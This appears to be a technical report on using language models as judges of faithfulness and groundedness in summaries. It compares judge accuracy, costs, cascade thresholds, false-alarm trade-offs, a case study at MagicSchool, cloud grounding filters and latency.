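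*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), compares small and large judges on four collections of summaries with human labels. AggreFact has summaries by models that predate ChatGPT, RAGTruth has summaries by early chat models such as GPT-3.5, and TofuEval has summaries of meetings. FaithBench has summaries by ten later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

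The researchers tried three prompts. Two show the judge the whole summary: the prompt from FACTS Grounding and a chain-of-thought prompt by Luo and colleagues. The third, from RAGAS, gives the judge a list of claims that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from the summary. These are the balanced accuracies, averaged over the four collections:

| Judge | Whole summary, FACTS prompt | Whole summary, Luo prompt | List of claims, RAGAS prompt |
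|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 58.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.9% | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4% | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.4% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 75.0% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 77.4% | 73.0% |

With the Luo prompt, the large version of Qwen scored 10 points higher than the small one, and the large version of Llama scored 15 points higher. GPT-4o added only 2 to 4 points more. Changing the prompt raised Qwen 72B's score by 8 points, so a team should try a few prompts before paying for a larger model.

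Splitting the summary into claims raised Llama 8B's accuracy by almost 10 points but lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and o3-mini. This fits the earlier suggestion that splitting mostly helps weak judges. But the prompts were also worded differently, so splitting may not account for all of the change in accuracy. For Llama 8B, a model almost nine times its size did the splitting.

### Showing the judge earlier mistakes

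FaithBench was the hardest of the four collections. It has 75 articles with ten summaries each, and its creators picked articles whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed on. GPT-4o with the Luo prompt was one of those detectors, so its score on the collection is probably too low. Annotators marked invented content as "benign" if it was true but absent from the article, "unwanted" if it was unsupported or contradictory, and "questionable" if they couldn't decide. Tamber and colleagues tested judges only on the clear cases, which were the unwanted and the fully consistent summaries. Even so, the best prompted judge, o3-mini, reached only 68.8%.

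The researchers then tested FaithJudge, a method that adds the other nine summaries of the same article to the judge's prompt, along with the annotators' notes on which words were wrong and what the article contained instead. With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. It caught 322 of the 396 faulty summaries and flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones. Qwen 7B reached 71.9% with the examples, higher than any of the larger models reached without them.

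The examples probably help because different models often make mistakes on the same passages. Tamber and colleagues describe a summary by Grok 3 that changed an article's description of a chemical from "reportedly carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic". A judge given an example in which people marked this change is better able to detect it in another summary.

FaithJudge needs people to annotate several summaries of each source, so it can't check a summary of an outage report that has just arrived. It suits leaderboards, where the sources stay the same and only the generators change. In ranking ten generators, it ordered 6 of the 45 pairs differently from the human annotations, while Vectara's older detector ordered 16 differently. A support team could put annotated mistakes from past outage reports in the judge's prompt, but Tamber and colleagues didn't test the judge with examples from other sources.

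### What newer models score

All of those models are now old. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 more recent judges and includes their fees. One of them, JEV, is a typed decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text. This table shows the judges' accuracy on 3,000 short answers checked against a supplied text, and on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in reasoning, mathematics and programming.

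| Judge | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Answers checked against a text | Hard reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.04 | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 86.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | 83.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.04 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.89 | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 88.4% | 93.1% |

GPT-6 Astra costs 277 times as much as JEV but was only 1.1 points more accurate at checking answers against a text. On the reasoning pairs, it was 14.5 points more accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that the cheaper judge is about as accurate when the text directly supplies the verdict, but less accurate when it has to work the verdict out. Most claims in the outage summary can be checked directly against the text, but the refund clause is closer to a reasoning problem.

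Errors in the labels hide part of the larger judge's advantage. On 240 of the short answers, JEV disagreed with 30 labels and GPT-6 with 32, so the two looked about equal. But when a person rechecked the disputed answers without seeing the labels or the verdicts, they confirmed only 10 of JEV's apparent mistakes and 4 of GPT-6's. Label errors may also hide differences between judges on 400 longer summaries in the study, where JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 all agreed with between 69% and 70% of the labels.

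Two judges can also get the same score while making different mistakes. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks models by how well they decide whether a document supports a claim. Its data now come from 11 human-labelled collections. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested JEV and GPT-6 Astra on 495 of these claims. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

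| | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 77% | 86% |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 18% | 27% |
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over collections | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

GPT-6 let through far fewer unsupported claims, but it also wrongly flagged more supported ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the same pattern for a different set of judges on 2,992 claims. An unnamed frontier model caught 79.5% of unsupported claims and passed 79.7% of supported ones. Two commercial decision models caught about 67% and passed about 89%.

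If a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm, the stricter judge may be worth its price. But a team can also make a decision model stricter by raising the probability it requires to pass a claim, which is free but causes more false alarms. Neither study compared the judges at equal false-alarm rates, which would show how much of the difference a team can get only by paying for the stricter judge.

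### Small checkers trained for one task

A small model can do much better if its developer trains it only to check support. The training needs thousands of examples of supported and unsupported text, and labeling them by hand is slow, so developers usually have a larger model write them. In one method, described by Lakara and colleagues, a program finds the names, dates and other specifics in a sound summary, and a language model replaces some of them with false values. The model then paraphrases some sentences and adds unsupported information. The altered outage summary might give the wrong date and mention a contractor.

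Lakara and colleagues kept the faulty version close to the original in style, because a model trained on pairs that differ in style can learn to tell the styles apart without learning to recognise errors. They used the pairs mainly to train generators, but a checker needs the same kind of pairs.

According to *FaithLens* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was trained on 35,000 examples written by Llama 3.1 405B, so a small model reproduces some of the skill of one almost 60 times its size. FactCG, with 435 million parameters, was trained on examples in which several facts must be linked to reach a verdict. The open version of HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's original leaderboard, has 110 million parameters. HHEM's training data include human annotations from RAGTruth, but Vectara does not disclose the details.

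Later checkers return more than a verdict. FaithLens trains a model to explain its verdict, and *InFi-Check* (2026) trains two 8-billion-parameter models to name the type of error. The newest entries on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard are decision models, several with 27 billion parameters.

Training can make up for a large difference in size. In tests on whole summaries by Tamber and colleagues, MiniCheck 7B averaged 73.5%, about the same as the prompted 70-billion-parameter models and at least 8 points higher than the prompted models its own size. HHEM averaged 65.8%, the same as Qwen 7B, which is over 60 times larger.

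More recent results are similar. As of mid-November 2026, the 27-billion-parameter nimble-v4-max had the best published average on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, at 79.5%, and a 9-billion-parameter version reached 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson's frontier model scored 79.6% on their sample, but they asked it only one question with one prompt. The differences at the top are too small to mean much, since a review cited in FaithLens found that 6.6% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark were mislabelled and another 9.1% were ambiguous.

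*SIRIN* (2026) has the strongest result for a trained small judge. It reports AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random faulty response as more likely to be faulty than a random sound one. Guessing gives 50%. On the three kinds of text in RAGTruth, a trained Qwen3 4B scored between 91.8% and 93.5%, compared with 82.0% to 88.8% for GPT-5.4 mini with only a prompt. The small model was trained on expert annotations for the same tasks, which a team with a new kind of document wouldn't have.

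### Where trained checkers fail

Small checkers can do badly on material unlike their training data. MiniCheck 7B scored between 79% and 80% on three of the collections that Tamber and colleagues used, but 55.7% on the fourth, FaithBench, which is barely better than guessing. FaithBench was difficult for every judge, and GPT-4o fell to between 62% and 66%, so a larger judge reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Some subjects are difficult for all of them. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, the leading systems all scored about 60%, as did Hobbs and Hinson's frontier model.

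A checker can also fail when only the type of text changes. In SIRIN, small classifiers that can't generate text scored 80% to 82% on answers to questions but 62% to 63% on summaries.

The two decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's study also did worse on long sources, averaging about 80% when the source had fewer than 200 words and between 74% and 75% when it had 800 or more. The short and long sources came from different mixes of collections, so length may not explain the whole drop. But many business documents and patient records run to thousands of words, much longer than most of the sources in this evidence.

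The averages also hide a weakness on ordinary summaries. One of the 11 collections consists of CNN articles with summaries of several sentences, most of them right apart from a single detail. One decision model passed 97% of the sound summaries but caught only 21 of the 57 faulty ones. The six systems with the highest averages scored 64% to 68% on this collection, while the frontier model scored 75% on a sample of it. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, GPT-6 scored 69% on these summaries and JEV scored 49%, although only seven of the summaries in that test were faulty. A team that checks multi-sentence summaries of long articles may therefore gain more from a large judge than the leaderboard's averages suggest.

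Splitting a summary into parts may recover some of that gain. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, checks each part with two decision models and sends it to the frontier model unless both confidently find support. It caught 33 of the 57 faulty CNN summaries. It got 15 cases right that the decision model got wrong, and in 8 of them, reading one sentence at a time had exposed the wrong detail. AI agents did this error analysis.

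Claims that depend on several passages are the hardest to test, because most benchmarks don't separate them from other claims. FactCG's training data target weakness on such claims, and JEV's results on reasoning suggest that the weakness persists. JEV matched GPT-6 at judging whether a chat response was good, but scored 28 points lower on logic puzzles.

### The cost of one check

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

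cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Based on do Rosario and Atef's token counts and costs, which use list prices from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Output tokens include any reasoning, even if the provider doesn't show it to the customer.

A judge that checks a 300-token summary against an 8,000-token source in one call, with 700 tokens of instructions, reads 9,000 tokens. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning and verdict, the check costs 9 cents for input and 2.5 cents for output, or 11.5 cents in total.

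Checking the summary claim by claim costs far more, because the judge rereads the source for every claim. Suppose the judge splits the summary into 20 claims of 25 tokens each, then checks each claim in a separate call and writes 100 tokens about it. It reads 175,500 tokens in total, and the check costs $1.88.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt starts the same way, so the instructions and source have to come first and the claim last. Discounts vary, and some providers charge extra to store the text. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, checking the 20 claims costs 39 cents.

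| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per summary | Cost per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary, one call | 9,000 | 500 | $0.115 | $115 |
| 20 claims, all in one call after splitting | 10,200 | 2,500 | $0.23 | $227 |
| 20 claims, separate calls, with caching | 175,500 | 2,500 | $0.39 | $392 |
| 20 claims, separate calls, no caching | 175,500 | 2,500 | $1.88 | $1,880 |

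Caching would save less than a cent on the single call, because only the instructions repeat from one summary to the next. It also doesn't lower the cost of output. If the judge reasoned for another 2,000 tokens, any of these checks would cost 10 cents more, nearly doubling the price of the single call. Putting all the claims in one call is cheaper than caching, but the judge must then check 20 claims at once and may be less careful with each.

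JEV costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and its output is free. At that price, 20 separate checks of the same claims would cost less than one cent. But JEV can't write the list of claims, and having GPT-6 write it would cost 3.5 cents, several times as much as the checks. Keeping the total cost low therefore requires a cheaper model to write the list.

The judge's output is short, but its input includes everything the generator read, so checking a summary isn't necessarily cheaper than writing it. If the generator's prices are a tenth of the judge's, writing the summary costs about one cent and checking it in one call costs 11.5 cents, which makes each summary about 13 times as expensive. That is still far less than the cost of ten minutes of a clinician's time, which is how long a human check takes according to Croxford and colleagues.

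Even a small fee per text can rule out the best judge when there are many texts. Kochelka and colleagues had over 100,000 texts to score. They found Claude Opus 5, the judge that agreed best with people, "prohibitively expensive at full scale" and used Kimi K3 instead. A team that needs only an average score could run the expensive judge on a random sample of texts. A run-time check can't rely on a sample, because every summary needs a verdict.

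### Passing the doubtful cases up

A team can give every claim or summary to a cheap judge and ask the expensive judge only about the doubtful ones. Researchers call this escalation, or a cascade. If the cheap judge costs c per check, the expensive one costs C, and the cheap judge passes up a share e of the checks, then:

expected cost = c + e × C

Escalation saves money as long as e, the fraction of checks escalated, is below 1 − c/C, where c and C are the costs per check of the cheap and expensive judges. If the cheap judge costs a tenth as much as the expensive one, the team saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of the checks.

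In a cascade simulated by do Rosario and Atef, JEV passed 29.9% of claims on to GPT-6. The formula gives a cost of $0.05 + 0.299 × $8.93, or $2.72 per 1,000 claims. The actual cost was $2.92 because doubtful claims cost more than average to check, so a budget based on the average fee will be slightly too low.

The cascade was as accurate as GPT-6 alone (74.1% and 73.8%) for a third of the price, but it let through 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6. Sending a similar share of claims to GPT-6 at random gave 73.4% accuracy, and the test was too small to show a real difference between the three accuracy figures. On this evidence, the saving came from asking GPT-6 less often, and JEV's confidence may have contributed little.

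Li and colleagues tested almost ten times as many items and got a clearer result. Their cascade accepted JEV's verdict when its probability was at least 0.9 and sent the other 23% of items to GPT-6. The cascade was 90.2% accurate, compared with 89.0% for random escalation at the same cost and 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. On checking answers against a text, the task closest to groundedness, it sent only 17% of items to GPT-6, and its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of GPT-6's at a fifth of the cost.

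The right threshold varies a great deal between tasks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the cascade had to pass up none of the ordinary chat comparisons, 11% of the answers checked against a text and 90% of the hard reasoning pairs. A team therefore has to set the threshold on its own material. Li and colleagues recommend running both judges on about 100 labelled items and giving each item a score d. It is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the expensive judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The team then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

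mean of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of items. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of how the cascade compares with the expensive judge, so the rule limits the likely loss to two points. In one of their tests, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on the labelled items. The pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3, so they moved to 0.95. With about 100 labels, this rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%, compared with using the mean alone.

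The team also shouldn't report the cascade's accuracy on the items it used to choose the threshold. When Do Rosario and Atef did this as a demonstration, accuracy appeared to be 75.8% instead of 74.1%, and the cost appeared to be $1.62 instead of $2.92.

### What a guarantee covers

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) offer a stronger assurance. The user chooses a level of agreement with people, such as 80%, and the paper proves that the verdicts the system gives will reach it. The system starts with cheap judges, moves to stronger ones when they are unsure, and gives no verdict if none is confident enough. On a set of chat comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement, a cascade that included the small Mistral 7B reached that level and gave verdicts on almost 80% of the cases.

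The method compares pairs of responses, so its guarantee would need to change before a team could use it to check single summaries. When faults are rare, a judge that passes every summary already agrees with people most of the time, so the team would need a guarantee about the share of faulty summaries that get through. This guarantee would also hold only for summaries like those used to set the threshold, so the team could no longer rely on it if the generator or the kind of source changed.

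### When the cheap judge is sure and wrong

Escalation can't correct a mistake that the small judge makes with high confidence, because the case is never passed to the larger judge. For example, the small judge might well report with high confidence, but wrongly, that the source supports a refund clause. The summary would then never reach the larger judge, even though the team is paying for that judge to catch such errors.

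JEV gave the wrong verdict a probability that rounded to 100% on 10 of Do Rosario and Atef's 495 claims. Li and colleagues found that a misleading style made high-confidence errors more common. In cases where JEV's probability was at least 0.9, it was wrong 1.5% of the time when the better of two answers was the more elaborately written, and 7.9% of the time when the worse one was. Fluent summaries with one false detail might cause similar errors.

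The larger judge may also repeat the smaller one's mistake, since judges' errors are correlated. JEV and GPT-6 were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, three times as many as independent errors would produce. Even a system that sent GPT-6 exactly the claims JEV got wrong would have reached only 82.9%.

A stricter rule for passing claims helps with the confident errors. At the highest threshold that Do Rosario and Atef tried, JEV sent 65% of claims to GPT-6. The cascade then let through 27 of the 198 unsupported claims, one fewer than GPT-6 alone, at $6.43 per 1,000 claims instead of $8.93. That saves 28% rather than two-thirds, and the researchers found this setting only after seeing the results. A team could also set separate thresholds, so that the cheap judge can flag a claim on moderate evidence but pass one only when its confidence is very high. Checking a small random sample of its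 confident passes with the expensive judge would show how often they are wrong.

### Size or difference from the generator

A team that spends money on a larger generator still needs a judge. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's figures from October 2026, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI invented content in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The judge has to be good at finding errors, and a team choosing one may wonder whether it should be larger than the generator or just come from a different developer.

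Several results suggest that a judge's ability matters more than any bias toward its own answers. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the supplied text only partly covers, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers and another model's, and scored its own 0.10 higher. When the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, it found many more unsupported additions from both models, and the difference between them disappeared. The smaller judge had mostly been too lenient with both models. The study covered only 30 cases and used no judge from another developer, so it can't rule out a bias that both Claude models share.

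*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compares Gemma 2 9B more directly with a larger judge, Claude Opus 4.7. Gemma agreed with human labels at a kappa of up to 0.62 on its own responses and between 0.38 and 0.59 on other models' responses, so it did no worse when judging its own work. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.74 to 0.76 on Gemma's responses and also did better than Gemma on the other models' responses.

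Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another and themselves on 511 responses. These are the numbers of responses that each judge flagged:

| Generator | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first. The judges differed much more in strictness, with Llama flagging more than twice as many of Gemini's responses as Gemini did. Gemini was lenient towards all three generators, so a team that looked only at Gemini's verdicts on its own responses could easily mistake leniency for favouritism.

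The judge doesn't have to be larger than the generator. Lakara and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and it detected errors in responses by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B reasonably well. Finding support for a claim can be easier than writing a good summary, particularly for a model trained only for that task. Among judges not trained for the task, size still makes a clear difference. When Zhang and colleagues hand-checked verdicts on single sentences, Qwen3 32B was wrong on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%.

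None of these studies varied size and developer separately while holding everything else constant. Still, the differences in ability are much larger than the self-preference described in earlier sections, and judges from different developers miss mostly the same faults. A team should pick the judge that catches the most faults at a tolerable false-alarm rate on the team's own kind of summary, and prefer one from a different developer only when judges do about equally well.

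## Using the verdict at run time

How many false alarms a team can tolerate depends on what the system does with a flagged summary. If it acts on each verdict, every mistake either gives a reader a faulty summary or withholds a sound one, whereas in a weekly report mistakes average out. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes acting on verdicts as changing the checking model from a measuring tool to an active part of the clinical workflow.

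At run time, the judge has no reference summary or annotated mistakes for the same source, and someone is often waiting for the result.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 summaries

Suppose a system writes 10,000 summaries, of which 3% are faulty, and its judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The judge flags 240 of the 300 faulty summaries and 485 of the 9,700 sound ones, so only 33% of its 725 flags are correct. The other 60 faulty summaries are among the 9,275 that pass, so the fault rate that readers see falls from 3% to 0.65%.

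The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds that a flagged summary is faulty = odds before the check × sensitivity / false-alarm rate

Before the check, the odds are 3 to 97. A flag from this judge multiplies them by 80/5, or 16, which gives 48 to 97, or 33%. The multiplier belongs to the judge, but the starting odds belong to the generator and its sources. The same judge therefore gives very different results at different base rates:

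| Faulty before the check | Flags per 10,000 | Precision of flags | Faulty among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 523 | 5% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 575 | 14% | 0.21% |
| 3% | 725 | 33% | 0.65% |
| 10% | 1,250 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 2,750 | 87% | 8.3% |

When a team improves its generator, each of the judge's flags becomes less likely to mark a real fault, even though the judge hasn't changed. The number of flags is also a poor measure of the number of faults. From the first row to the third, faults rise tenfold but flags rise by only 39%, because most flags in both rows are false alarms.

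When faults are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision more than raising sensitivity does. At a base rate of 3%, a judge that caught every fault but kept its 5% false-alarm rate would still be wrong in 62% of its flags. Halving the false-alarm rate, with sensitivity still at 80%, would reduce that to about half. *HalluGuard* (2026), which introduces a hallucination detector, accordingly reports how much its detector catches at fixed false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%.

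The assumed rates are realistic for an easy task. The published figures for Airbnb's judge of customer-support notes imply that it caught 73% of untruthful notes and wrongly flagged about 5% of truthful ones. Withholding every flagged note would have cut the share of untruthful notes from about 5% to 1.5%.

On long documents, the rates can be much worse. GPT-5, with the prompt that Google chose for FACTS Grounding, caught 68% of ungrounded responses and flagged 27% of grounded ones. If 3% of summaries were ungrounded, it would flag 2,859 of 10,000, and only 7% of those flags would be right. Some of its false alarms in that test may have been real faults that the raters missed, so these estimates may understate its accuracy.

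For omissions, the usual problem is low sensitivity. Suppose 10% of summaries omit something the reader needs, and the judge performs as well as the graded-facts method that Fox and colleagues tested (25% sensitivity, 2.7% false alarms). About half of its flags would be right, but a "complete" verdict would lower the chance of an omission only from 10% to 7.9%.

No judge is sensitive enough to catch every fault. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) points out that a detector with any miss rate above zero will let unsupported answers through at the volumes a large company handles. At the rates in the first example, the judge would pass 6,000 faulty summaries in every million it checked.

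### What to do with a flag

When the larger model flags a summary, the system can record the flag and show the summary anyway, attach a warning, send it to a person, have the generator rewrite it, or block it.

| Action on a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | An analyst's time, later | The team doesn't learn of the fault; the reader is no worse off than without a check |
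| Warning | The reader checks for nothing and may start to ignore warnings | The reader may take the lack of a warning as approval |
| Send to a person | Minutes of work and a delay | Nobody reviews the summary, because reviewers see only flagged ones |
| Rewrite | Seconds, fees and a chance of a new error | The faulty draft becomes the final one |
| Block | The reader loses a sound summary | The reader may trust the summary more because the system blocks bad ones |

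The natural first step is to log the judge's verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends a trial in "silent mode", in which the judge assesses real cases but clinicians don't see its verdicts. This lets the hospital find out how often the judge is wrong before its mistakes can affect patients. The review also recommends keeping audit logs, recording versions and retesting the judge periodically.

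A warning works best if it is specific. A support agent can't do much with "This summary may contain errors", but can confirm in seconds that "The report lists 300 customers who are still waiting for refunds". The specific warning also gives the agent the missing fact, even if nobody corrects the summary.

Human review takes a lot of time even with a decent judge. If each review takes ten minutes, checking 725 flagged summaries takes 121 hours, or half an hour for every faulty summary among them. Reviewing all 10,000 summaries would take 1,667 hours, so the judge still saves 93% of the reviewing time. Reviews should be quicker if the judge quotes the doubtful clause and the relevant part of the source.

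Blocking a summary does little harm if the reader can easily open the source instead, but it can do a lot if a support agent would then answer from memory. The same system can treat different faults differently, for example by blocking a summary that makes a false statement about card data and only attaching a warning to one that mentions an invented contractor. Running several checks can also increase the number of sound summaries flagged by mistake. If separate checks for groundedness and completeness each flag 5% of sound summaries, together they may flag nearly 10%.

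The action taken on a verdict has to remove the fault, because flagging it may achieve nothing on its own. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged an error, but no response removed it. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often a flag prevents one.

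### Deriving a threshold from the two costs

Let p be the probability that a particular summary is faulty, given the judge's score. Let M be the cost of showing a faulty summary and A the cost of acting on a sound one. Showing the summary costs pM on average, and acting on it costs (1 − p)A, if acting on a faulty summary costs nothing. The system should act when

p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act on any summary with more than a 1/21 (about 4.8%) chance of being faulty. This threshold applies to each summary separately. Even if 33% of flags are right overall, many of the flagged summaries may each have only a 2% chance of being faulty, and the system should let those through.

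Human review needs a different rule, because a review costs the same whether or not the summary is faulty, and reviewers miss some faults. If a review costs r, a missed fault costs M, and the reviewer finds a share h of the faults, then reviewing a summary that has probability p of being faulty is worthwhile when p × h × M > r. Suppose a review costs $10 and a missed fault costs $200. A reviewer who finds 80% of faults should see every summary with more than a 6.3% chance of being faulty. If the reviewer finds only 30%, roughly the share doctors found in the study of planted errors that Fox and colleagues cite, the threshold rises to 16.7%.

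A team has to use labelled summaries to find out how often a summary with a given score has a fault, because a judge's score isn't a probability. A 3 out of 5 doesn't mean a 40% chance of a fault, and neither does a groundedness score of 0.6.

Without such a scale, a team can still compare two settings. In the FACTS test, changing GPT-5's prompt caught 27 more faults but raised 51 more false alarms, or 1.9 for each extra fault. In that test, 21% of the responses were ungrounded. If only 3% were, the same change would catch 119 more faults in 10,000 summaries and raise 1,963 more false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. A threshold that suits a test set with many faults can therefore be far too strict for ordinary summaries.

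### Cutting false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts at MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers. The company runs 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure. They mostly monitor safety, tone and teaching quality, but one checks for ungrounded claims and another for requests that a response didn't address. The judges assess finished responses and put their flags in a queue for analysts, but don't block anything.

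Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined the failures and confirmed only 6% of them. Once, a vendor's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day. The responses hadn't become worse, but the team needed time to establish that.

The team made three changes. It ran most judges up to five times on each response, stopping at the first pass, and sent the response to the main queue only if every run failed it. A sound response therefore usually needed only one run. The team also chose a model for each judge, such as GPT-5.4 for mathematics and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone. Finally, it softened many rubrics so that a failure had to be unambiguous, dominate the response, or be visible in the response as a whole rather than in one item on a checklist.

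On 2,482 invented test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The judges also caught all 570 additional cases that the team had designed as flagrant failures.

The gain in precision is probably large even on new material, but these figures may exaggerate it. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases and checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, and the flagrant cases don't show how many moderate failures the judges now miss.

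Requiring every run to agree is also risky when a judge decides what readers see. If three runs made mistakes independently, the judge in the first example would raise about one false alarm in 10,000 summaries instead of 485, but it would miss 146 faulty summaries instead of 60. Runs of the same judge tend to make the same mistakes, so both changes would be smaller in practice. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the extra misses because their judges only add items to a queue, and they say the rule would be wrong for front-line moderation.

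If a groundedness check flagged only faults that dominate the response, it would miss the misleading refund clause, which is only four words long. MagicSchool didn't give its groundedness judge that rule, but did tell it to consider the response as a whole. The judge flagged 4.15% of the test cases before that change and none after it, though it still caught the flagrant failures. The completeness judge still raised 20 flags, all false alarms. Neither result shows that the method would find a single wrong detail in a summary.

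The most useful idea to copy is the pair of test sets. A team that makes its rubric less strict can run the judge on ordinary summaries to count the flags, and on summaries with planted errors to check that it still catches them. The planted errors should include small ones like the refund clause.

### Groundedness filters from cloud providers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer a groundedness check for live systems. Their documentation explains what the checks do, but buyers still have to measure how well the checks work on their own summaries.

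Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a filter for summaries and answers to questions in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The filter scores each response for grounding in the source and relevance to the user's query. The customer sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and the filter either blocks a response that falls short or just reports it. AWS suggests a high threshold for a customer-facing finance application because there is less tolerance for inaccurate content.

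The filter counts a whole response as relevant if any one passage is relevant to the query, so it doesn't check completeness. The outage summary would pass even if it left out the 300 waiting customers.

The filter comes in two versions that can give the same response different scores. The Classic version lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, while the Standard version allows for reasoning and conversational text. AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds if they switch. They can also switch by accident, because updating the filter's settings without naming the version resets it to Classic.

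Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* has settings for summaries and for medical text. A fast mode for live use returns only a yes or no, while a slower mode explains which parts lack support. An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites those parts to match the source. Microsoft has optimised the service for English only.

According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the check returns a result in under half a second. It treats each sentence as one claim and counts a sentence as ungrounded if any part lacks support. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of claims that the source supports. In the outage summary, the mention of the contractor would make the first sentence fail. The second would pass if the check accepted the refund clause, and the score would be about 0.67. One invented detail barely lowers the score of a long summary, so a team that wants to catch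 single errors should use the sentence-level scores, which Google also provides.

Amazon claimed at launch that its filter could catch more than 75% of hallucinations, according to BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024). How well the filter would work in practice also depends on how often it raises false alarms. If 3% of summaries contained hallucinations and the filter caught 75% of those, 32% of its flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 10% at a rate of 20%.

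### Delay

The best judge in the study by Croxford and colleagues took 22 seconds per check. That delay hardly matters if a doctor will open the summary the next morning, but it may be too long for a live chat. Many chat systems also stream their text, showing each word as the model writes it, so the whole response can't be checked before the user starts reading. AWS warns that with streaming, its filter may mark a response as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it.

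Rewriting takes even longer. *DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) measured the delay in a system that reads a technical paper and describes 21 characteristics of the paper's digital twin (a software counterpart of a physical system). A large judge model, GLM-4.7, scored each description from 1 to 5, and the generator rewrote any that scored below 4, at most twice.

The judge loop raised the average time for a whole run from 317 to 905 seconds. The extraction step alone went from 63 to 648 seconds, about ten times as long. Average accuracy across six generators and five papers rose from roughly 85% to 87%. Fiter and colleagues advise against using the judge where delay matters.

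The accuracy measure may understate the judge's benefit, because it counted only whether the system correctly reported each characteristic as present or absent. Correcting a detail in a description did not change the score. The task also differs from summarising. The times come from a shared cloud service, so their ratio is more informative than the individual values. Still, a team should measure how much a rewrite loop improves its summaries before making every reader wait for it.

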